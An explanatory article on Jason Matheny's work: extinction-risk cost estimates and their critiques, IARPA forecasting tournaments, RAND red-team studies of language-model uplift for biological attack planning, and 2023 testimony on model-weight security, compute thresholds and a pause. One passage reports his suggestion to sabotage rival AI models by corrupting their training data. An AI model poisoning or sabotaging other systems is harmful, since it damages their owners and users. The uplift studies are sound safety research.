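# Jason Matheny on catastrophic AI risk, model-weight security and national security

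## Matheny's career and the 2007 calculation of what preventing extinction is worth

Jason Matheny is an American economist who has led RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, since July 2022. Before that he worked on technology policy in the White House, founded a think tank on technology and security at Georgetown University, and directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Since the mid-2000s he has written and spoken about events that could kill much or all of humanity, and about what governments should spend to make them less likely. His main examples in 2007 were asteroids and engineered viruses, but by 2023, when he testified to Congress, they included the theft of AI models from the companies that train them.

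### From public health to RAND

Matheny came to the subject through public health. He holds a master's degree in the field and a doctorate in applied economics, both from Johns Hopkins University. He spent six months in India evaluating an HIV-prevention project. After working at the World Bank, he was a health economist at the Center for Biosecurity, where he worked on biological weapons and pandemics. He was also director of research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks.

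Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a program manager, and his programs included contests in forecasting world events. He directed the agency from 2015 to 2018, then became founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). From March 2021 to June 2022 he held posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), prepared for a House hearing, describes his role there as leading White House policy on technology and national security.

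RAND (2022) announced on 7 June 2022 that Matheny would become its sixth president and chief executive, and he started on 5 July. RAND's profile of him that August, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), listed his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the shrinking role of facts in public life. RAND's *Leadership* page, which includes lists of advisers updated in July 2026, still names him as president and chief executive.

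Much of Matheny's work since IARPA concerns AI and uses a few technical terms. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute but copying its weights takes very little, so a thief can gain a lot by copying a single file.

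### The asteroid calculation

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), published in *Risk Analysis*, applied a method from health economics to human extinction. Health economists compare projects by their cost per life-year, meaning one year of life for one person. Matheny estimated the cost per life-year of a defence against an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. Asteroids suit this calculation because craters and telescope surveys give some basis for estimating the probability of an impact, which no one has for an engineered plague.

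The estimate needs only a few inputs:

- Humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years. (*Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years, and *Homo sapiens* has used up about 200,000.)
- Ten billion people are alive at any one time.
- The chance of an extinction-level impact this century is one in a million.
- A $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would halve that chance.

A population of ten billion lasting 1.6 million years would have 16 quadrillion life-years (1.6 × 10¹⁶). Halving a one-in-a-million extinction risk lowers the probability of losing them by one in two million. Multiplying the two gives the defence's expected value, 8 billion life-years. At $20 billion for the defence, that is $2.50 per life-year. If humanity has only another 1,000 years ahead, the same calculation gives 5 million life-years at $4,000 each.

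Both prices are low. Newberry (2021) notes in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* that government programmes commonly value a life-year at more than $100,000. But almost all of the 8 billion life-years belong to people not yet born, and the result depends on treating their non-existence as a loss. Some philosophers deny that creating happy people has any value in itself. On their view, only people alive at the time of the impact count. If there are ten billion of them, with an average of forty years left each, the defence saves about 200,000 expected life-years at around $100,000 each, which is borderline by ordinary government standards.

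### Why the paper does not discount future lives

Discounting means counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today, usually by a fixed percentage a year. It is routine in public budgeting, and it changes this result more than any other choice. Matheny opposed discounting future lives but published the alternatives:

| Treatment of future life-years | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
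| No discounting | $2.50 |
| Declining rate | $140.65 |
| Constant 1% a year | $40,000 |
| Constant 3% a year | $120,000 |
| Constant 5% a year | $200,000 |

At a constant discount rate *r*, ten billion life-years a year for 1.6 million years add up to ten billion divided by *r*. At 1%, that is a trillion life-years, the equivalent of 100 years without discounting. At 5%, it is the equivalent of 20 years. The declining rate behind the $140.65 figure discounts the future much less, leaving the equivalent of about 28,000 years.

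Matheny rejected the usual reasons for discounting when the benefit is life itself. Impatience explains why people prefer money now, but it gives no ethical reason to count a person for less because they are born later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today would count as much as about 130 lives a century from now. Economists also discount because later generations will probably be richer and get less from an extra dollar. Matheny accepted this reasoning for consumption, but argued that being alive is worth no less to someone in the year 3000 just because many others have lived before.

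A better reason to discount is that later generations may never exist. Matheny replied that this chance belongs in the estimate of how long humanity will last, and that discounting for it as well counts it twice. A constant rate also describes the uncertainty poorly. A 1% rate, treated as a yearly chance of extinction, would give humanity less than one chance in 10,000 of surviving another thousand years, which is more pessimistic than the estimates of almost anyone who has studied the question.

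Spending on asteroid defence now still has an opportunity cost, because money invested at a 5% return grows about 130-fold in a century. A society could invest the money and buy the defence later. Matheny answered that research on countermeasures also builds on itself, and that spending may be able to do much good for only a few centuries, if settling space then makes humanity harder to wipe out.

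These are strong arguments against discounting lives merely because they come later. But the case for the $2.50 figure also depends on how long the future is likely to be, which these arguments don't establish.

### What the paper said about other dangers

Matheny used the asteroid as an example and did not think it the most pressing threat. He suggested that bioterrorism may be the most severe of the risks that already existed in 2007. Engineering a virus takes less knowledge and less specialised equipment than building a nuclear weapon, and a pathogen copies itself once released. Matheny listed two more distant dangers, self-replicating nanotechnology and computers that improve themselves until they surpass human ingenuity and can devise new weapons. The paper mentions AI only in that brief reference. Matheny gave no cost per life-year for either biology or computing because nobody could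 supply the equivalent of the one-in-a-million figure.

A year later, Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008) took up the same theme for a general audience in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it just before the Large Hadron Collider's first test, when some people feared that the machine would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Delaying The Inevitable* (2008), they propose colonising space sooner rather than later as perhaps the most effective protection, because a species that occupies a wider range is harder to wipe out. This proposal matters to the 2007 calculation because a future of 1.6 million years is hard to reconcile with a dangerous present unless something eventually makes humanity safer.

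### Newberry's re-estimate

Newberry set out to update Matheny's figure by replacing the cost of a hypothetical asteroid defence with the actual cost of finding asteroids. Surveys since the mid-1990s have tracked more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, for about $600 million. Newberry puts a price on that work in two ways.

One version of the calculation ignores extinction. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of striking within a century, and would kill an estimated 1.9 billion people. If early detection gives a 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage, the surveys cost about $31,600 per life saved. The other version considers only asteroids of 10 km or more, with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of impact per century. Newberry assumes that such an impact has at least a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that humanity has about 10¹⁴ lives ahead of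 it if it stays on Earth. On these assumptions, the cost is $18,000 per life saved.

At eighty years per life, $18,000 per life is about $225 per life-year, some ninety times Matheny's figure. The surveys cost much less than a $20 billion defence, but under Newberry's assumptions the money is about 1,500 times less likely to save humanity. Most of that difference comes from Newberry's 1% chance that an impact would cause extinction. Matheny's one-in-a-million figure assumes the impact would wipe out the species, while Newberry points out that people live in very varied environments and have technology that might help some survive. The 1% is a placeholder and a lower bound, so the true difference may be smaller.

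Even if the 2007 estimate of $2.50 per life-year were a hundred times too low, the defence would still cost only $250 per life-year. Asteroid detection was also worth buying without any argument about distant generations, because the $31,600 figure is far below the roughly $9 million that governments place on a statistical life.

It is less clear whether more of this work is worth funding now. Newberry puts the remaining risk of extinction by asteroid this century at 1 in 150 million and estimates that a further $1.2 billion of work would cost just under $1,800 per life. The calculation multiplies 1 in 150 million by the whole human future. But Newberry's earlier inputs, a 1 in 1.5 million chance of an impact and a 1% chance that an impact causes extinction, already give a 1 in 150 million risk of extinction before any survey began, and the surveys must have lowered it. If 1 in 150 million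 is instead the remaining chance of an impact, it must also be multiplied by that 1%, which raises the cost to about $180,000 per life. Either way, Matheny's one-in-a-million input is out of date, largely because astronomers did the kind of work his paper recommended.

### Is extinction a special case?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) cite Matheny's paper as an example of a wider argument that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to this argument, preventing extinction should come first because a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would be terrible but the survivors could rebuild, whereas one that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden accept a zero discount rate on welfare but question the assumption about rebuilding.

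They assume that governments already divide spending among risks so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good for people alive today. A donor who cares about all generations should then look for risks whose long-run damage is large relative to their immediate damage. Extinction destroys 100% of both the present and future populations, a ratio of 1. If populations always recover from smaller disasters, those disasters have ratios below 1, so the donor should prioritize preventing extinction.

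Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on why people have children. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit population, so survivors have more land each and raise larger families until the population recovers. If social norms fix family size, a population that falls by half stays down by half, and the ratio is 1 for disasters of any size. In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a labour shortage raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, an initial loss above about 13% leads to a proportionally larger permanent loss. Only the Malthusian model supports the assumption of recovery, and it describes modern fertility badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen.

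Alexandrie and Eden add the deliberately odd example of saving a life with malaria bed nets, for about $5,000, and then giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital, for another $40,000. The added capital keeps wages and wealth per person unchanged, so in the Becker-Barro model the population stays larger permanently. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, $100 spent this way would save 2.75 × 10¹¹ of them, compared with 300,000 for asteroid detection in an earlier estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The same reasoning applied to Matheny's 16 quadrillion life-years gives a cost of about two cents per life-year, roughly a hundredth of the cost for asteroid defence. They warn against taking such numbers literally, because the calculation requires one model of fertility to hold indefinitely.

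The objection is to ranking extinction prevention above everything else, but Matheny claimed less than that in the 2007 paper. He anticipated the worry that his calculation would divert money from programmes against AIDS or hunger, and replied that such programmes also reduce risk, because a healthier and more contented world is less likely to fall into catastrophic war or terrorism. Funding bed nets is consistent with that reply. He does not explain in the paper why a disaster that spares some people would be temporary.

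### What a dangerous future is worth

The most damaging criticism concerns the 1.6 million years. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind ignore background risk. If humanity escapes one danger, it still faces all the others, and if those are large, it will probably not survive to have the long future that the calculation counts as the benefit of escaping.

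If ten billion people are alive throughout every century, each century contains 10¹² life-years. If each century also carries the same chance *r* of extinction, the expected number of future life-years is 10¹² multiplied by the sum of (1 − *r*), (1 − *r*)², (1 − *r*)³ and so on. An action that lowers this century's risk by an amount *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds 10¹² × *f* / *r* life-years, so the same reduction adds fewer life-years when the background risk *r* is higher.

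Thorstad uses as his example a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion program that cuts biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, the program costs $18 to $50 per life-year saved. That cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 with a background risk of 20% a century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the program lowers risk only in the present century.

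The formula carries over to Matheny's asteroid defence, where *f* is one in two million:

| Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year of the asteroid defence |
|---|---|
| 20% | $8,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 |
| 1% | $400 |
| 0.1% | $40 |
| 1 in 16,000 | $2.50 |

Matheny's headline price thus corresponds to a steady extinction risk of about 1 in 16,000 per century. Surveys of researchers and individual authors have put the risk for this century alone nearer to 15 or 20%. The paper's pessimistic case, in which humanity lasts 1,000 more years and the price is $4,000, matches a risk of 10% per century, so Matheny had already covered much of the range that Thorstad's objection raises. He also avoided another error on Thorstad's list, treating a reduction in risk across all future time as something people today could achieve, because his asteroid defence reduces risk in only one century.

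In principle the paper answers the objection, since Matheny held that later risks belong in the expected length of the future, so the dispute is over that length. One defence of a long future is that risk will fall, perhaps after people settle other planets, as Matheny suggested in both 2007 and 2008. Thorstad mostly sets that hypothesis aside. A reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, offers a second defence, pointing out that uncertainty about the level of risk favours the lower estimates. Someone who gives equal odds to a lasting risk of 20% a century and one of 0.1% should average the life-years, nearly all of which come from the lower-risk case. On those odds the asteroid defence costs about $80 per life-year. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the optimistic half of a guess.

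Thorstad also questions Matheny's assumption of a steady population of ten billion. Fertility is below replacement in most developed countries, and projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears suggest that only twenty to thirty billion more people may ever be born. If thirty billion people each lived eighty years, Matheny's asteroid defence would cost about $17,000 per life-year. Long-range fertility projections are weak evidence about the next ten thousand years, but Matheny's assumption that the population will stay at ten billion for 1.6 million years is also a guess.

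None of these corrections alone raises the cost of the asteroid defence above the $100,000 that governments will pay for a year of life, but several raise it well above the roughly $100 per life-year that Thorstad gives for the best global health programmes. The corrections also multiply when combined. A background risk of 20% a century and Newberry's 1% chance that a large impact would cause human extinction together give a cost of $800,000 per life-year, so a government using its normal standards would reject the project.

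## What controlled tests found: forecasting tournaments and AI help with biological attacks

Matheny's 2007 method required a probability, which nobody had for engineered viruses or AI. At IARPA he funded research into whether people can estimate useful probabilities for events without a long statistical record. The research covered wars, elections and price movements a few months away rather than extinction.

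### The forecasting tournament

Matheny became interested in forecasting after reading *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The book drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In a 2023 Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny described the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as multi-trillion-dollar decisions. He reasoned that making the forecasts behind such decisions even one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and he thought it odd that society spent so little on trying to improve them.

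IARPA invited proposals for the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE) in June 2010. It wanted software that could combine the judgments of more than 1,000 analysts in different places, according to Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010). When Matheny became IARPA's director, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies credited him with conceiving, developing and managing ACE (ODNI, 2015). Tetlock, whose team won the ACE contest, also said in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the project was largely Matheny's doing.

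The tournament began in September 2011 with five university-based teams, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers answered about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Every day each team combined its volunteers' answers and sent the resulting probabilities to an independent evaluator, which compared them with the plain average of forecasts from a control group, whose members had no special training and worked alone. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, says the target was to beat that kind of benchmark by more than 50%.

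IARPA measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. The winning team's papers add up the gaps for both outcomes, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.5. The rule also penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so. Claiming 90% raises the expected score to 0.50, no better than answering 50%. The evaluators averaged scores over every day a question stayed open, so teams scored better if they were right early.

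### How the Good Judgment Project won

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. Its best methods put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that these methods beat the control group's average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The government case study puts the margin over the benchmark at about 70%, and ODNI says only that ACE improved accuracy by more than 50%. The project met IARPA's target on any of these figures. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

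The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, which show what caused some of the improvement. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

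These are the average Brier scores from the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

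Working in teams helped throughout, most of all near the end. Training helped people who worked alone but made little difference to teams, except in the middle two weeks. Tetlock and colleagues attributed a gain of about 10% to training, another 10% to teams or prediction markets, and 10% to recruiting and keeping better forecasters.

The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's volunteers, 60 people whom the project put into five elite teams. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky. That is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how much the elite teams contributed, because the project didn't assign people to them at random. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't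 know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same flattering title.

The largest measured gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from how the project combined forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Matheny explains that each judgment contains some truth, some random error and some systematic bias. Averaging works because it cancels much of the random error, and some of the bias if people rely on different information.

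Tetlock illustrates that last step with five advisers who each give a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they all rely on the same report, 70% is the right answer. If each has separate evidence, the probability should be higher. Starting from even odds, five fully independent pieces of evidence of that strength would imply a probability of nearly 99%. Real advisers share much of what they know, so the statisticians used past questions to estimate how much to adjust the forecast, and in Tetlock's example they raised 70% to roughly 85%. He said the adjustment occasionally went badly wrong.

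Individual forecasters also made large errors. When they declared an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

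Matheny's programme produced strong evidence that cheap methods improve forecasts of ordinary political events. The forecasting questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and had clear answers. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in the same way, and a forecaster's record on elections and border clashes may be a poor guide to how well they judge dangers that have never occurred.

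### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

ACE is best known for the claim that its superforecasters beat professional analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read secret intelligence. *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported this in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. The main published comparison, by IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, came later and compared something different.

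Goldstein's team used 139 questions from the third year of ACE. The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a 60% chance. The analysts traded points instead of money. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, with an average score of 0.15 compared with 0.23 (lower is better).

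That method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They say there is no direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market. They also note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his figure probably came from somewhere else.

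The way each side combined its forecasts explains much of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers did better than the analysts only after the project's statisticians had weighted and adjusted the volunteers' answers. Goldstein's team also chose the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

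The analysts in the market may not have been typical either. They were a small group who chose to take part and received regular feedback on their accuracy, as Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019). They may have been better forecasters than their colleagues, but many were probably answering questions outside their specialities.

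A system of volunteers using public information and a good formula outperformed a thinly traded market of people with security clearances, but the evidence doesn't establish that the volunteers had better judgment. Nobody has published how the agencies' own analysts would have done if the same formula had been applied to their forecasts. That comparison would matter most to an agency deciding what to do.

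### Why the agencies did not adopt the methods

ODNI said in 2015 that Matheny had successfully transferred ACE's technology to the intelligence agencies. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programs and found very little use of that technology. The agencies had circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include results from the project's kind of polling in a finished intelligence report.

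The analysts' prediction market fared only slightly better. It collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one interviewee thought only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's research mandate. No other office took the market on permanently, and its funding ran out in 2020.

Bureaucratic politics came up as an obstacle in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the methods were in 48%. Only 8% of the interviewees mentioned difficulty of use, and the same share complained that the methods were opaque. Samotin and colleagues found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so they probably favour the methods more than people across the agencies do.

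Matheny gave Statecraft a similar account, saying that working analysts liked the tools, but managers had little reason to keep them going and few leaders enjoy having their "homework graded". He would still put the National Security Council's main questions on a forecasting platform, including what would follow from a particular decision. As head of RAND, he told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that he would love to see more prediction markets.

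### Other forecasting programs

Matheny also managed IARPA's Open Source Indicators program, which looked for early signs of unrest and disease in public data. For that program, Naren Ramakrishnan's group at Virginia Tech built EMBERS, a system that forecast the rise and fall of Brazil's protests in June 2013. Matheny also ran FUSE, which searched scientific papers for emerging technologies. Kathleen McKeown's group at Columbia University, working under FUSE, found that the full text of papers predicted a concept's later influence better than bibliographic records alone. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition then combined people with algorithms. Tetlock, who did not compete in it, said the algorithms struggled with the kind of geopolitical questions IARPA asked and that people did better. In 2020, while Matheny was director of CSET, the center opened a public forecasting platform called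 Foretell. In one of its contests, a team that included Yagudin earned a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team designated "top forecasters". The University of Maryland later ran the platform as INFER, before it moved to RAND.

Algorithms have improved a great deal since the hybrid competition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, compares language models with people on a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025 superforecasters still led the best model, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The institute projected then that models would catch up around November 2026.

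### Does AI help people plan biological attacks?

In 2007, Matheny named bioterrorism as perhaps the most severe existing risk, and in his March 2023 testimony he called for more biodefence spending. Later in 2023 he told Statecraft that the developers of DNA synthesizers, machines that make genetic material to order, had never asked whether they could build in security. He wanted AI developers not to repeat that mistake. He praised the major AI companies for using red teams, people who act as adversaries, to find out how others might misuse their models. He argued for precaution but gave no estimate of how much a language model would help an attacker.

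In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), RAND researchers Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest tried to measure that help by asking three-person teams to play attackers and write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks and could spend up to 80 hours per person. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model.

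The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2023, but the main comparison involved about a dozen teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The study tested only planning, so it could not show whether a model would help someone carry out laboratory work.

In June 2025, two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, reached a more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. They described people who had completed difficult technical projects without formal training, and judged that three models released in 2024 could give useful guidance on relevant laboratory work. They had no control group, so their paper gives reason to doubt the earlier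 reassurance but does not measure the added risk.

Two trials published in 2026 provide some of the missing measurements of how much language models help novices with biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The research group Active Site tested physical laboratory work, randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

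The gap between the two results suggests that practical skill was still a barrier for beginners in 2025, as Brent and McKelvey's critics would expect. But the novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five laboratory tasks. Active Site's pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

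## Testimony and expert analysis: stolen model weights, chips and the case against a pause

Before the results of any of these biology experiments were out, Matheny was urging Congress to act on AI. He testified before four congressional committees between February and June 2023. In February, in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he warned that new tools in synthetic biology could let a state, a group or a single person build viruses able to kill many millions of people. He added that AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale. From March onwards he spoke mainly about AI, and said it might also help people make biological weapons.

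### Why AI is hard for governments to handle

Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, gave four reasons why these threats are hard for a government to deal with. Private companies build the technology, often outside the country's national security frameworks. It advances faster than governments make policy. The people who can assess it mostly work in the private sector and have rarely worked on national security. Intelligence agencies also have few of the usual signs for telling harmless uses of AI from hostile ones, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner is designing medicines or pathogens.

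Matheny expanded on the cyber threat when he answered questions at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's March hearing, transcribed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He pointed out that language models write computer code as well as prose. If they kept improving, he said, many more groups could mount cyberattacks that only states could manage in 2023. The same tools would help defenders, and he did not know which side would keep up.

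Matheny spoke to Congress about weapons, theft and accidents, not human extinction. He came closest to that broader concern in June, when he asked for research on "designing agents that will persistently follow a set of values in all situations". When Representative Jay Obernolte objected that software has no human qualities such as trustworthiness, Matheny compared AI to seat belts and antilock brakes, which people trust because they work reliably in varied conditions. He used the phrase "existential risk" in his interview with Schneider that year, so he may have chosen the narrower framing to suit Congress.

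Matheny's short March and April statements cite sources for America's lead in AI, China's plan to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese and Russian military programmes, but none for the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The testimony is therefore good evidence of what Matheny believed and wanted, but weak evidence of how large the danger was.

### What he asked for

Anyone who wants to build a dangerous model needs chips, a large training run and then the finished weights. Matheny proposed controls at each stage:

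- The government should keep strong export controls, which require a licence before certain goods go abroad, on the best AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It could license harmless uses of chips that someone can slow down remotely. It should also consider tracking where powerful hardware goes.
- Companies should report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, could supply the authority.
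- Cloud companies should apply know-your-customer screening, meaning checks on who their customers are, before anyone trains a large model on their machines.
- Federal contracts with AI developers should require similar screening, and security good enough to prevent theft.
- Developers should assess risks before training very large models, and run safety tests and red-team exercises before releasing them.

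He also wanted the government to fund research on chip-level controls that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards. He called this a possible "moon shot" and did not suggest that the technology was ready.

The government could impose the contract terms without a general AI law. Matheny compared them to the Common Rule, the federal standard for protecting research participants. As he described it, an institution with a federal contract must hold its partners to that rule even on work the government doesn't fund. A cloud company that sells to the Pentagon would likewise have to screen all its customers. Only the reporting rules would apply to a developer that owns its data centres and has no federal contract.

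### How much computing the thresholds would catch

In April, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence* that companies report any cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, any training run above 10²⁷ bit operations and any model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). In June he gave a figure of 10²⁶ operations, which is about 60% higher than April's threshold when both are in the same units. AI developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, and one operation on such numbers counts as 16 bit operations, so April's threshold was 10²⁷ ÷ 16, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order that October also used 10²⁶.

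The chip threshold is much lower than the training threshold. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of the best chips of 2023, and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, a thousand chips would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would take over nine months, and a hundred thousand about 29 days.

An owner of 1,000 chips would have to report years before it could finish a training run large enough to require reporting. This would give the government early warning of who was gathering hardware, but many organisations that will never train a frontier model would also have to file reports. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

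### The pause

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that April, Senator Mike Rounds asked the witnesses whether America's competitors would ever consider a pause. Matheny answered that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also doubted that democracies could use the time well enough to lead on norms and standards.

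Later in the hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny named cyber and biological weapons against which there are no reliable defences. He thought these would most likely come from a model that someone had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to "get their cybersecurity together".

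These answers are compatible. If rivals can copy the weights, they gain from every American advance. A short pause to improve security might therefore protect the American lead better than continuing would, despite the usual objection that rivals would catch up during a pause. Matheny did not take the argument that far. He never estimated how long the labs would need to improve security, and he recommended federal security requirements, which need no foreign agreement.

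His main objection to a pause was the difficulty of verifying it, which some of his own proposals would reduce. Inspectors could check a pause far better if they knew where the large stocks of chips were, instead of having to take each country's word. No system provided that information in 2023, and reporting rules for American companies would not have shown what Chinese companies were doing. "Close to impossible" was a reasonable judgement at the time, but it depended on a lack of monitoring that governments could remedy.

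Matheny was willing to slow rivals by other means. Besides export controls, he suggested researching how to break other countries' models, for example by corrupting their training data. Such sabotage would make an international agreement even harder to reach.

### Licensing and open release

Matheny told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States needed a licensing regime for large models and the compute behind them. Developers of models above a certain size and capability would have to guarantee that the models were secure before deploying them, and could not share them freely around the world. In March he had already urged caution about open-sourcing large language models, which means publishing the weights for anyone to download. In June he explained that nobody can take a model back after release, so red teams should test the largest models before they are released.

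Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, made the case for openness at the same June hearing. In the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he credited most recent progress to openly published research and free software, including the research behind the "T" in ChatGPT. He argued that openness lets small companies build their own products, lets outsiders look for bias, and offsets the power of the largest firms. He thought secrecy had slowed the United States more than China.

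Representative Ted Lieu asked how America could lead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue replied that America led because of open science. That is a better argument for publishing research than for publishing the weights of the most capable models. A rival that has only read the research must still pay to train a model, but it can avoid that expense by downloading the weights of a finished one.

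The two men also disagreed about what to regulate. Delangue wanted rules for particular uses, as with ordinary software. In reply to a similar suggestion, Matheny said that people may not know the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so the model itself needs testing. Rules on use suit harms such as biased lending, where a regulator can already supervise the bank, but terrorists seeking weapons would ignore such rules, so Matheny's approach suits that risk better.

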